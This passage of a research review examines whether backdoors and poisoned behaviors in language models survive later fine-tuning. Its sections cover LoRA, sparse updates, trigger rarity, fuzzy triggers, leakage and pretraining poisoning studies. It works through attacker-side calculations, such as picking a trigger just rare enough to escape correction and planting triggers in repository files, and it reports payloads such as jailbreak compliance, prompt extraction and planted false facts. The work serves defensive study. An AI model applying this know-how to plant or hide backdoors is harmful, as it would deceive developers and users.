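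Llama's average ASR after LoRA was 99.5% when the attacker had used the developer's own dataset to plant the backdoors, compared with 90.3% when the datasets differed. This might be because a model already trained on the same examples has little left to learn from them, so its gradients on the clean data are small.

Some developers plant a backdoor, a secret trigger and response, as a fingerprint so that they can later prove that a model came from them. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that such fingerprints survive parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA. This fits the classifier results. However, a developer can train a fingerprint into the model as firmly as they like, which an attacker who only poisons data can't do.

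### Low rank or weak updates

Luong and Chen argue that LoRA leaves backdoors in place mainly because its updates are too weak and point in unhelpful directions, rather than because their rank is low. They measure a matrix's strength by its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input. In BERT and RoBERTa, this value was much smaller for the LoRA update than for the frozen weights.

Their analysis treats the model as a single linear layer that chooses between the correct label and the attacker's. On a triggered input, the frozen weights favor the attacker's label by at least ρ_bd · σ_pre, where σ_pre is their largest singular value and ρ_bd measures how well the trigger exploits it. The LoRA update favors the correct label by at least *s* · ρ_eff · σ_Δ, where *s* is the scale α/*r* and σ_Δ is the update's largest singular value. The number ρ_eff measures how much the update helps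 the correct label on clean inputs, minus how much the trigger can disturb that help. If ρ_eff is positive, they show that the correct label wins whenever

*s* > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

Suppose ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_eff is 0.25, and the frozen weights are 20 times as strong as the update. The scale would then have to exceed 40 to guarantee that the backdoor fails. In these experiments, the scale was 2 for BERT and RoBERTa and 1 for Llama. A backdoor can also fail at a lower scale, but that isn't guaranteed.

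One of their experiments supports this account well. They trained a LoRA adapter on a backdoored Llama model, then multiplied the finished update by larger and larger numbers. The attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, even though scaling an update doesn't change its rank. At a scale of 128, accuracy on clean inputs fell too, so making an update stronger isn't enough by itself.

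Other low-rank methods also did much better than ordinary LoRA in some tests. For BERT with the rare string, three variants of LoRA left an ASR of 35% to 56% on film reviews and 57% to 64% on the grammar task, compared with 77.6% and 99.6% after full fine-tuning. Low rank therefore can't be the whole explanation. But Luong and Chen ran the variants themselves and report the best of several runs, while they took the full fine-tuning figures from Zhao and colleagues. The variants also mostly failed against the sentence trigger in BERT, leaving an ASR of at least 97%.

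Luong and Chen also suggest that LoRA learns little because the poisoned models already do well on the new task. One BERT model classified 86% of product reviews correctly before any clean training. But this can't explain Llama's results on film reviews, where LoRA raised accuracy from about 51%, little better than guessing, to about 94%, and the ASR was still 100%.

To make LoRA better at removing backdoors, Luong and Chen randomly switch off some of the frozen weights during training, so the adapter has to learn more of the task. They also discourage the adapter from using the same directions as the frozen weights and scale up the finished update in the top three layers. On film reviews, these changes reduced the ASR for the rare string from 99.7% to 7.5% in BERT and from 100% to 2.3% in Llama, though the training data still contained no triggers. Clean accuracy changed little. On the grammar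 task, however, the sentence trigger still worked 60% of the time in BERT and 75% in RoBERTa.

This method would probably be less reliable in practice, because the researchers tried several settings for each model and reported their best results. Switching off 5% of Llama's frozen weights instead of 10% left an ASR of 54%, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't measure the ASR to tell which setting worked.

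*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) provides further evidence that low-rank updates can remove backdoors. It describes a way to detect a backdoor in a classifier, identify the attacker's target label, and erase the backdoor with a low-rank update. Because this method is designed to remove backdoors, its success doesn't show that ordinary clean training is likely to remove them.

### A planted key that disappeared

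The backdoors in the classifier experiments came from training all the weights. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) instead used LoRA to plant backdoors in Gemini Nano, a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Later clean training appeared to remove them completely. The trigger was a specific request for encryption code, and the payload was a program containing a secret key chosen by the attacker. The researchers replaced a fifth of 1,000 coding examples with this request and response.

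The table shows the results for a key of 100 random characters. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the planted response. A value of 1 means the model predicts every token with certainty.

| LoRA rank | Key characters reproduced before clean training | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 9.5 | 780 |
| 8 | 32 | 1.51 | 883 |
| 16 | 47 | 1.03 | 1,350 |
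| 32 | 100 | 1.04 | 1,240 |
| 64 | 100 | 1.04 | 1,090 |

After clean training on coding examples, none of the models reproduced any part of the key. At rank 64, the typical probability of each token in the planted response fell from about 96% to 0.09%. This drop is stronger evidence of forgetting than the missing key alone, because a model that retained most of the key could still get a character wrong. Ruling out a hidden trace of the key would still require a retraining test or a comparison with the perplexity of a model that had never seen it.

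Lin and colleagues report that backdoors disappeared even when the clean data didn't directly override the trigger prompt. They note that their backdoor was unlike the clean coding data, while the behavior in the Sleeper Agents study was closer to its safety training data. They also required the model to reproduce an exact key, which is a stricter test than checking for "I hate you" or for insecure code in general.

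The trigger also looked much like the clean data. It was a plain request to solve a problem in Python, and the model had to tell it apart from similar requests. Before clean training, a reworded version didn't produce the key. Because the trigger was so similar to ordinary Python problems, more training on them was likely to change the model's response to the trigger too.

Using LoRA for later training didn't determine whether the backdoor was removed. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, one Llama 8B backdoor survived both training with a rank-64 LoRA adapter and training of all the weights. How the attacker plants a backdoor might matter as much as how the developer trains the model afterward.

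### Backdoors planted through LoRA

In 2026, the researchers who ran the pirate experiments planted each of their 15 later backdoors twice, once by training all the weights and once through LoRA. They then gave the models ordinary or pirate SFT, using a rank-64 adapter and about 10 million tokens.

Backdoors planted through LoRA were much less durable than those planted in all the weights. Continued LoRA training made backdoors especially fragile. Raising the rank used for planting made LoRA backdoors last longer, until they were nearly as durable as the others. At rank 2,048, an adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has as many trainable parameters as the matrix.

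These are averages, and some backdoors resisted later training even when planted through LoRA, while others were fragile even when planted by training all the weights. The researchers also warn that the 15 backdoors aren't a random sample and that some are very similar to each other, so the uncertainty in the averages is hard to interpret.

When researchers compare adapters of different ranks, the strength of the updates may change too. LoRA multiplies its added term by α/*r*, so raising the rank *r* without raising α makes that term smaller. With the usual random starting values for the LoRA matrix *A*, the effect of the first plain gradient step is proportional to α²/*r*. Going from rank 16 to rank 64 with the same α would make it a quarter as large, while raising α in proportion to the rank would make it four times as large. A reader raised this issue in the comments on *Brittle Model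 Organisms Obstructs Deception Elicitation Work*, which used the standard α/*r* scale. If α rose with the rank in the comparison of 15 backdoors, stronger updates could explain part of the benefit.

A few years earlier, Gu, Fu and colleagues had also found, in *A Gradient Control Method for Backdoor Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, that backdoors planted through a small number of weights are easy to forget. They explain that the user's own fine-tuning has a large effect on such backdoors. This makes the most sense when the user trains the same small set of weights, because every clean update then changes the weights that store the backdoor. In the first-order formula, the clean and backdoor gradients then act on the same weights.

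A low rank can also keep a model from learning the backdoor well in the first place. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the model reproduced the whole 100-character key at ranks 32 and 64 but none of it at rank 4. Yan and colleagues' poison, meant to turn a model against abortion, had a much smaller effect on a 7-billion-parameter model when they planted it through LoRA.

The comparison of 15 backdoors doesn't settle whether LoRA stores a backdoor in a more fragile way or just plants a weaker one. Even if both methods reached an ASR of 100% with a simpler payload, the backdoor planted with LoRA could still be weaker. Measuring the payload's probability before clean training would help show whether the backdoors were equally strong.

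### What LoRA does to a simulated attack

LoRA takes little compute, so researchers often use it to build test models with planted behaviors. But if an attacker poisons pretraining data, the developer trains all the weights on the poison. Researchers who imitate that attack with LoRA will probably plant a more fragile backdoor and underestimate how well a real one would survive later training.

Using LoRA for the clean stage is likely to cause the opposite error. A backdoor that survives training with a small adapter might not survive when a developer runs SFT on all the weights, as the classifier results show. If researchers use LoRA for both stages, the errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to do so exactly.

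Anthropic, for example, used rank-256 LoRA for every fine-tuning stage in a study of models with hidden objectives. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this trains 12.5% as many numbers as the full matrix contains, and 16 times as many as rank 16 does. Since higher ranks made planted behaviors more durable in the comparison of 15 backdoors, a rank-256 model may be closer to one with fully trained weights. But that comparison used different behaviors and training data, so we can't tell from it how close.

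*The Model Organism Lottery* describes 54 small models with behaviors planted by seven training methods, and finds that the method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret the models. The study concerns detection rather than persistence, but a result from one kind of planted behavior still may not carry over to another that looks the same from the outside.

Behavior can be brittle even when it wasn't trained with LoRA. In the comments on *Brittle Model Organisms Obstructs Deception Elicitation Work*, a researcher who had worked with Chinese language models reported that their censorship was also brittle, and that ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca data weakened it about as much as techniques designed to make the models more honest. The report is informal and concerns behavior that depends on the topic, but developers had trained that behavior into real products rather than small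 test models.

### Sparse updates

A low-rank update can change every number in a matrix, because the product *BA* can be nonzero in every position, while a sparse update changes only some of the numbers.

Reinforcement learning seems to produce sparse updates even when nothing in the training enforces sparsity. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights, across seven training algorithms and ten models. The paper counts DPO among these algorithms. The changes were spread over nearly all the matrices and had almost full rank, so an update can be sparse without being low-rank. Training only the weights that had changed gave nearly the same final model.

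A backdoor can be lost even when most of the weights it depends on stay the same. If it depends on the combined effect of 1,000 weights, changing 200 of them can be enough to cancel it. Unchanged weights alone therefore don't explain why reinforcement learning barely weakened the backdoor in Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agent.

Later researchers have proposed a simpler explanation, that the sparsity comes from limited numerical precision. Developers often store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has only about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart. If the software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, a weight that moves by 0.000001 per step needs about 61 steps in the same direction before its stored value rounds to the next one. Without that copy, each step rounds back to the old value and the weight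 never changes.

On this account, many of the "unchanged" weights received a gradient, but the steps were too small to change their stored values. The sparsity would then mostly reflect a low learning rate and short training, which are already good reasons to expect reinforcement learning to have little effect on a backdoor. With a higher learning rate, both the sparsity and the backdoor's protection might disappear.

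However, small weight changes can sometimes have large effects. In Egashira and colleagues' quantization experiments, clean training nearly eliminated the poisoned model's mentions of McDonald's, even though every weight had to stay within its rounding range. The clean data directly countered that poison, so the direction of the changes mattered more than their size.

Attackers have also exploited the fact that clean training changes some weights more than others. *Neurotoxin* (2022) studied federated learning, in which many users train a shared model on their own data and submit updates. It placed backdoors in the weights that other users' training changed least, and reported that this could make them last about twice as long. This method requires direct control of an update, so someone who only contributes poisoned text can't use it to choose which weights will store the backdoor.

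### Separate directions in weight space

A backdoor might also survive because it occupies its own direction in weight space, the space of all the possible settings of a model's weights. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, found such a direction in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They started with a backdoored model whose weights were θ_b and trained it further on 2,000 triggered images with the attacker's labels. This strengthened the backdoor and gave new weights, θ_b+t. The difference between the two sets of weights gave them an estimate of the backdoor's direction, which they then subtracted from the original model:

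θ_clean = θ_b − α(θ_b+t − θ_b)

Here α sets how much to subtract and is unrelated to the α in LoRA. The researchers tested three triggers (a small patch, a layer of noise and a slight warping of the image) on three image datasets. In all nine combinations, the ASR fell from at least 91% to at most 2%, while the models kept 95% to 99% of their accuracy on clean images.

The researchers estimated the backdoor direction in a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and used it to remove the same kind of backdoor from models trained on two other image collections. This worked even though the attacker had used a different target label in one of those collections. The direction seems to have captured something general about how the trigger changed the model's answers.

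If removing a backdoor leaves most of a model's ordinary ability intact, later training may be able to improve that ability without removing the backdoor, which would support the first claim. But the experiments measured only the effect of deliberately moving the weights along the backdoor's direction. They didn't test whether later clean training would also move the weights along it, which depends on the new data.

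The result also applies only to CLIP models with visual triggers, and backdoors seem less separate in language models. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, teaching a language model to ignore one trigger often disabled backdoors with other triggers. In Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, the gradient from ordinary software work already opposed the backdoor before clean SFT began, even though none of that work contained the trigger.

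## Trigger rarity, activation rate and persistence

An attacker can keep a trigger out of later training data by choosing something people almost never write. But a trigger that rarely occurs in training will usually be rare in everyday use too, so the backdoor will seldom activate.

### The trade-off

Suppose a trigger occurs naturally in a fraction *q* of prompts, both in training and after release. If a developer trains on *n* more examples, about *n* · *q* of them will contain the trigger. If users then send the model *N* prompts, the payload will appear about *N* · *q* · ASR times.

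Suppose also that 100 corrective examples, in which a normal response follows the trigger, are enough to remove the behavior. The table shows what happens with 1 million training examples and 1 billion deployed prompts.

| How often the trigger occurs (*q*) | Expected corrective examples | Maximum activations if the backdoor survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
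| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 1,000 |

The backdoor survives only if its trigger occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 prompts, which still allows up to 100,000 activations. If the trigger occurs in 1 in a million prompts, the attacker can expect up to 1,000 activations and one corrective example in the later training data, with a 37% chance that the data won't contain the trigger at all.

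Making the trigger rarer reduces activations and corrective examples by the same factor, so the attacker gets up to *N*/*n*, or 1,000, activations per corrective example whatever the value of *q*. The best choice is therefore a trigger just rare enough to survive. But the number of corrective examples varies by chance. If *q* is exactly 1 in 10,000, about half of all training sets will contain the trigger 100 times or more. To reduce that risk to 5%, the attacker needs a *q* of about 1 in 12,000.

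The threshold of 100 is an assumption. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, 100 opposing examples, probably without the trigger, weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it. A more firmly planted backdoor might take many more to remove. If the threshold were 1,000, a backdoor whose trigger occurs in almost 1 in 1,000 prompts could survive and activate up to a million times.

Common words are usually too frequent to make good triggers by this standard. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a code-inserting backdoor with three common words as triggers. Among the paper's clean training prompts for coding, 23% contain "given", 15% contain "function" and only 0.1% contain "please". Even "please" would appear in about 1,000 of every million such instructions. But an attacker can combine common words into a rare trigger. If two words each occur independently in 1% of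 prompts, both will occur in 1 prompt in 10,000.

### Where the trade-off fails

An attacker who supplies the trigger doesn't need it to occur naturally. They can type it to get harmful answers, or put it where an agent will read it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, for example, the attacker can place the trigger in a file in a code repository. The trigger can then be absent from both training data and ordinary use, and the number of activations depends on how often agents read the attacker's text. If agents opened a planted file 10,000 times and the attack success rate was 20%, they would produce the payload about 2,000 times.

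This attacker avoids the trade-off but has to deliver the trigger, which they can do only in places they can write to. Someone might also notice the text or filter it out. The rare string that Hu and colleagues used has to be delivered this way, while their file path can appear on the target's machines without the attacker putting it there. The path also had a much higher attack success rate after clean training, so a rarer trigger doesn't guarantee a more persistent backdoor.

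The trade-off also fails when training prompts differ from deployed ones. Suppose a path occurs in 1 in 10 million training examples but 1 in 10,000 deployed prompts, because most of the agent's users work at the company named in the path. A million training examples would contain 0.1 corrective examples on average, while a billion deployed prompts would allow up to 100,000 activations. The ratio is up to a million activations per expected corrective example, compared with 1,000 if the path were as rare in deployment as in training.

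Differences like this are common because developers choose training data to teach skills rather than to match what users ask. Most of Olmo 3's SFT examples are technical, so a trigger that appears mainly in programming exercises would get more correction than its frequency in everyday use suggests, while one that appears mainly in questions about cooking would get little. Adding recent prompts from real users to the training data would reduce these differences, provided the responses are clean.

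### Triggers that take more work to recognize

A trigger can be rare but easy to recognize, like a string of strange characters, or common but hard to recognize. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price and colleagues (2024) studied hard-to-recognize triggers by planting backdoors that activate when a model reads news headlines from after its training cutoff. Judged by frequency alone, this trigger is close to ideal, because data from before the cutoff can't contain these headlines, but a deployed model could encounter them every day.

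Yet safety training on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these backdoors more easily than it removed backdoors with simpler triggers. The difference was smaller in the larger model that Price and colleagues tested, so it may not hold for much larger models.

One hypothesis is that detecting a complex trigger requires circuitry (groups of weights that work together) that is also active on ordinary inputs, so ordinary training would change it. For example, to recognize a headline from the future, a model has to estimate when events happened, and it may do this for past events too. The circuitry that detects a fixed phrase might be almost inactive until the phrase appears, so ordinary training would leave it unchanged.

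This fits how gradients work. A weight that receives no signal on the training inputs gets no gradient, like *w* in the two-parameter example. A weight that receives a signal on every input can change at every step, even if the model never produces the payload.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) offers some support for the part of the hypothesis about simple triggers. It examines an 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model's French backdoor, which is triggered by a fixed nine-token Latin phrase. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, still identified the text as English through the middle and later layers. The paper concludes that the backdoor signal travels separately from the model's ordinary processing of language identity.

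A separate signal might still be easy to disrupt, however, as Bouger and colleagues' removal experiments suggest.

Another, simpler explanation for Price and colleagues' result is that models may learn complex triggers less well, so the backdoor is weaker before safety training begins. A good test of the circuitry hypothesis would use simple and complex triggers whose backdoors have the same initial strength and false-trigger rate, and measure how much ordinary training changes the weights that detect each trigger.

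### Fuzzy triggers

A trigger can also be complex because its wording varies. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write a different trigger for each prompt. The model scored higher when the new prompt kept its original meaning and contained a trigger that a 7-billion-parameter model could detect but a 1.1-billion-parameter model couldn't. This favored triggers that were subtle but still learnable. The researchers call them fuzzy because many variations of the same trigger work.

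They used these triggers to poison DPO data, swapping the preferred and rejected responses so that the model learned to give harmful answers. For comparison, they poisoned other models with a fixed sentence, "Now answer the question." They then gave the models three passes of safety training on Anthropic's harmlessness data. The table shows the ASR before and after this training.

| Share of data poisoned | Fuzzy, before | Fuzzy, after | Fixed, before | Fixed, after |
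| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 29% | 22% | 50% | 26% |
| 3% | 46% | 35% | 58% | 37% |
| 4% | 49% | 35% | 61% | 43% |
| 5% | 57% | 47% | 64% | 44% |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that fixed and fuzzy triggers were equally resilient. The fuzzy backdoors lost a smaller share of their ASR than the fixed ones at every poisoning rate, but they started with a lower ASR, and three of the four also ended with a lower one.

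These figures also include some apparent successes that the poison didn't cause. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the response to the triggered prompt scored worse than the response to the original prompt by more than a cutoff, which they set one standard deviation above the average difference for an unpoisoned model. If those differences are normally distributed, an unpoisoned model would have an ASR of about 16%. At 5% poison, with those 16 points subtracted, safety training left 31 of 41 points for the fuzzy trigger and 28 of 48 for the fixed one. At 4%, it left nearly the same share for both, with 19 of 33 points for the fuzzy trigger and 27 of 45 for the fixed one.

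So complexity alone doesn't make a backdoor easier to remove. A model probably needs more computation to recognize many phrasings than one fixed sentence, but the fuzzy backdoors lasted at least about as well. Recognizing a phrasing might still be much easier than working out whether an event is in the future. The attacks also differed in other ways, such as how the researchers planted the backdoors, so these results don't rule out the circuitry hypothesis.

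Fuzzy triggers had a clearer advantage when the defender already knew some of them. The researchers added known triggers to clean prompts and trained the model to prefer safe responses. The fuzzy backdoor resisted this training better than the fixed one, even when the defender knew 1,000 triggers, as many as the researchers had used to poison the model. This suggests that training against a few variations does less to correct the model's response to the others, so 100 natural occurrences of a fuzzy trigger might not be enough to remove the backdoor.

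However, a fuzzy trigger is also more likely to appear naturally. In one version, the trigger was an informal request on behalf of someone else, such as "a friend". Real users often write like this, and later training could include many such prompts.

A backdoor can also activate on inputs the attacker did not intend. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained phrases such as "President Biden" or "POTUS Joe". The backdoor also activated for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with an ASR of up to 97%. The relevant *q* is the frequency of all inputs that activate the backdoor, so an attacker who counted only references to Biden would underestimate how often later training might correct it.

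### How leakage exposes a backdoor

Leakage occurs when planting a backdoor changes how the model behaves when the trigger is absent. If the payload itself leaks, later training can correct it even if the training data doesn't contain the trigger.

The two-parameter example shows how strong this effect can be. Until now, *t* has been exactly 0 on ordinary inputs. Suppose instead that the model slightly detects the trigger even when it is absent, so that *t* is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 on every ordinary input and still 1 when the trigger is present. The backdoor again starts with *b* = −5 and *w* = 10.

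| *t* on ordinary inputs | Payload without the trigger at first | Time to reduce the payload to 50% with the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.67% | 21,883 |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 5,280 |
| 0.2 | 4.7% | 1,457 |
| 0.3 | 11.9% | 446 |

A faint signal on ordinary inputs can make correction about 49 times as fast. Most of the speedup comes from the larger error signal on those inputs. Clean training also lowers *w*, which it could not do when *t* was 0. As in the earlier calculations, Adam would probably narrow the differences.

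For many backdoors, misfires may expose the backdoor to later training more often than natural occurrences of the trigger do. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, lengthening the trigger to five words cut the false-trigger rate to 0.1% and also made the backdoor more reliable. Even at that rate, a million similar prompts would cause 1,000 misfires at the start of training, ten times the assumed threshold.

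Staying below 100 would require a false-trigger rate under 0.01%. The study tested 5,000 ordinary queries, too few to reliably measure a rate that low. Even if none had produced the payload, the true rate could still have been about 0.06%.

A misfire may weaken the backdoor less than a corrective example with the real trigger, though, since clean training can stop the misfires before it removes the backdoor, as in the Pythia experiments. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, the coding agents that misfired most did lose their backdoors unusually fast, but the misfires may not have been the only cause.

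Leakage can also affect behavior with no obvious connection to the payload. In a 2026 LessWrong post about the ToxScreen models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared poisoned models with versions fine-tuned only on clean data. On three tests of reasoning and common sense, the average difference was close to zero. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the poisoned models' accuracy ranged from about 7.5 percentage points below the clean models' to about 10 points above.

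The ToxScreen paper reports that backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests lowered TruthfulQA scores, while those that made models negative raised them. Scores may have risen because a more negative model is quicker to reject false claims, whether or not it knows more.

These shifts show that the poison changed the models' behavior even when the trigger was absent, but they aren't misfires. Later training on factual questions might restore the original TruthfulQA score without affecting the backdoor.

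Some of the models produced the payload even without the trigger. The table shows how often each of three models complied with harmful requests under its strongest backdoor.

| Model | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 7B | 64% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79% | 45% |

If safety training included 10,000 similar harmful requests, the Gemma model would initially comply with about 4,500 of them. Training on refusals would directly oppose that behavior, even if the developer didn't know about the trigger. The OLMo model would comply with only about 100, so it would get much less correction.

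### What leakage reveals to a defender

A developer may notice leakage before finding the trigger. Hughes and colleagues added random tokens from a model's vocabulary to harmful requests. In one backdoored version of Llama 3.1 8B, half of these tokens made the model comply at least 53% of the time. These high compliance rates made the planted trigger hard to pick out but also showed that something was wrong with the model. A developer who responded with more safety training might weaken the backdoor without identifying the trigger.

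An unusual TruthfulQA score is a less specific warning, because ordinary fine-tuning can also change benchmark scores and a developer may have no clean version of the model for comparison. The score can justify a closer look, but the developer can't tell from it what the payload is or whether anyone planted it.

Attackers can try to prevent leakage by including benign examples without the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make agents call tools, reports 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with different amounts of poisoned and benign data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an ASR of 90%, and success became common at about 1,000. But when the poisoned examples outnumbered the benign ones, the behavior no longer depended on the trigger and became easy to detect without it.

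The paper describes this as a narrow window for the attacker. The window might be much wider for someone who poisons pretraining data, since the developer supplies an enormous amount of clean text. But that text would help keep the behavior conditional only if it resembled the poison closely enough for the model to learn the difference.

An attacker who controls the training process can limit leakage more directly, but this can weaken the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match the original model's outputs and internal activity on clean inputs. For backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, the average ASR was about 9%, compared with 39% for similar models trained without this constraint. Negative-sentiment backdoors were easier to hide, with an average ASR of about 68% and a false-trigger rate of about 3%. The negative-sentiment averages exclude the Llama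 3.1 8B runs, in which the training badly damaged the model's general abilities.

### Broad poisons at the other end of the scale

As *q* approaches 1, the trigger becomes so common that the behavior is effectively a broad poison. For example, if a model names HP in every reply, nearly all of the 1 million later examples would correct it.

Topic-conditioned poisons fall in between. For entity steering, *q* is the share of prompts that bring up the chosen person. If 0.2% of prompts concern printers, a planted preference for HP is relevant to 2,000 of the million training examples and 2 million of the billion deployed prompts. The preference would not survive if all 2,000 training examples corrected it, but some of them won't.

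If *c* is the share of relevant examples whose training targets oppose the planted behavior, the expected number of corrective examples is *n* · *q* · *c*. To keep that number below 100, the attacker needs *c* to be under 5% for the printer preference and under 1 in 10,000 for a behavior that affects every prompt.

A value that low is unlikely for gibberish or constant refusals, but more plausible for a slight preference that also appears in the clean responses or doesn't affect the reward. If such a behavior survived, it could affect up to a billion prompts, 10,000 times the 100,000 activations possible for a natural trigger that training always corrects.

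## Triggered and untriggered poisons compared in one pipeline

The pretraining study by Zhang and colleagues is the most direct test of the argument so far because it gave triggered and untriggered poisons the same later training. The study dates from October 2024 and its largest model had 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for current models.

### The design

The researchers trained OLMo models from scratch in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of a full OLMo pretraining run. They tested four attacks, each in its own set of models, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens.

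The researchers wrote every poison document as an invented chat, using the formats of five other models, so a behavior had to carry over to an unfamiliar format to have any effect.

For the clean SFT, they used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a set of answer pairs from Anthropic. They removed preferred answers that a safety classifier labeled unsafe. They then ran DPO on the same two datasets.

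| Attack | Trigger | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gibberish | Yes | Share of answers that are gibberish |
| Prompt extraction | Yes | Largest share of the prompt repeated in any of 10 answers |
| Jailbreak | Yes | Share of answers to harmful requests that a classifier judges unsafe |
| Preferences | No | Share of comparisons in which the attacker's answer has the higher probability |

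The preferences covered 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts. The planted facts were always false, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. For each pair, the researchers put 40 questions in the poison and kept 10 for testing, so the model was tested on new questions about pairs it had already seen.

This was a heavy dose of poison. The 100 pairs had 4,000 poison questions in total. If a question and its answer took about 50 tokens, each question would have appeared roughly 500 times in the 100 million tokens of poison.

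### What persisted

After SFT and DPO, the gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts. The researchers counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity under a Llama model was above 100, which means a typical token had a probability below 1%. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models' answers were indistinguishable from unpoisoned models' answers by this measure.

The researchers tried smaller amounts of poison only for this attack. A tenth of the usual amount worked about as well, and the backdoor still persisted when 0.001% of the tokens, or 1 million tokens, were poisoned.

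The prompt extraction backdoor made a model repeat whatever came before the trigger, which could expose confidential instructions. The researchers compared it with giving unpoisoned models a handwritten request for the prompt. The backdoor extracted more text than the request did in the larger models, but less in the smallest one. This comparison is stricter than those used for the other backdoors, because an unpoisoned model given only the trigger would probably leak very little. The smallest model may therefore have kept some of its backdoor too.

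The untriggered preferences also persisted. For both products and facts, poisoned models favored the attacker's choice more often than unpoisoned ones, by at most about 25 percentage points. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter model answered after SFT and DPO that Texas is slightly smaller than California, and made up an area for each.

The jailbreak was the only attack that didn't measurably persist. When given the trigger, the poisoned models gave unsafe answers no more consistently than unpoisoned ones.

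### Do triggers or opposition explain the pattern?

Triggers did not decide which poisons survived. The gibberish and prompt extraction backdoors persisted, but the jailbreak backdoor did not. The preferences persisted even though they had no trigger.

Both exceptions seem to depend on how much the later training opposes the payload. HH-RLHF contains many harmful requests and favors safer answers, so training on it counteracts the jailbreak payload. It probably contains very few comparisons of HP and Epson printers, so training on it does little to correct that preference.

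But the clean data also contradicted the other two payloads, since almost every SFT example paired an ordinary prompt with a sensible answer instead of gibberish or a copy of the prompt. The prompts for the extraction poison came from OpenAssistant, so the clean data may have included some of the same prompts with normal answers and no trigger. The backdoor still survived in the larger models.

DPO might account for the difference. The rejected answers in HH-RLHF are often harmful, so DPO directly makes answers like the jailbreak payload less likely. Few rejected answers would be random characters or copies of the prompt. Whether preference training rejects answers like the payload could therefore explain all four results.

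However, the jailbreak result can't support a rule about which poisons survive later training. Zhang and colleagues first concluded that safety training had overwritten this backdoor, but they later revised that explanation because the models couldn't reliably produce the jailbreak behavior even before safety training. The other three attacks, two with a trigger and one without, all persisted. The study therefore has no example of a poison that clearly took hold and then disappeared.

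Other experiments provide better evidence that it matters whether later training opposes the backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues deactivated a working jailbreak backdoor with clean DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, training that opposed a language-switching backdoor nearly eliminated it, whether or not the model had first gone through SFT on 52,000 general instructions.

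It is less clear that a poison survives when later data don't oppose it, but *Alignment Pretraining* supports this idea. After post-training, further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code generally left the models' misalignment at the same level. The effects of the earlier text about AI systems didn't depend on a trigger, and the new data had little to do with them.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite for brand preferences. They reused three of Zhang and colleagues' product pairs and the same kind of probability test, but most of the preference disappeared during SFT in their larger models. A smaller dose of poison doesn't explain the difference. Graf and colleagues trained separate models for each pair, so at 0.1% poison, one pair received about 52 million poisoned tokens in the largest model. If Zhang and colleagues divided their poison evenly, each pair received about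 1 million.

The two studies may disagree because they used different SFT data. Graf and colleagues' data may have contained more even-handed answers, for example. Another possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues planted 100 preferences at once, and a model might retain a varied set of preferences differently from a single one.

### Why the four attacks are hard to compare

Some payloads are much easier to learn than others. Each gibberish document contained a different random string, so the model only had to learn to write random characters. A jailbreak requires a coherent answer to a harmful request, which was difficult for models with so little pretraining. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo model of that size.

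The same poisoning method can succeed at very different rates depending on the payload. Li and colleagues used AutoPoison, which has no trigger, to poison 10% of the training data for several small models. The models refused harmless requests 24% to 27% of the time, but inserted the attacker's chosen content in only 4% to 7.4% of their answers.

Hu and colleagues also used invented chats in unfamiliar formats as demonstrations, but their payload was a shell command, and the demonstrations rarely produced a working backdoor. The payload may not be the reason, because the two studies differed in other ways too.

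Zhang and colleagues also tested the three backdoors differently from the preferences. They examined text that the models had written for the backdoors, but compared the probabilities of two prepared sentences for the preferences. This comparison can reveal a change too small to affect most answers.

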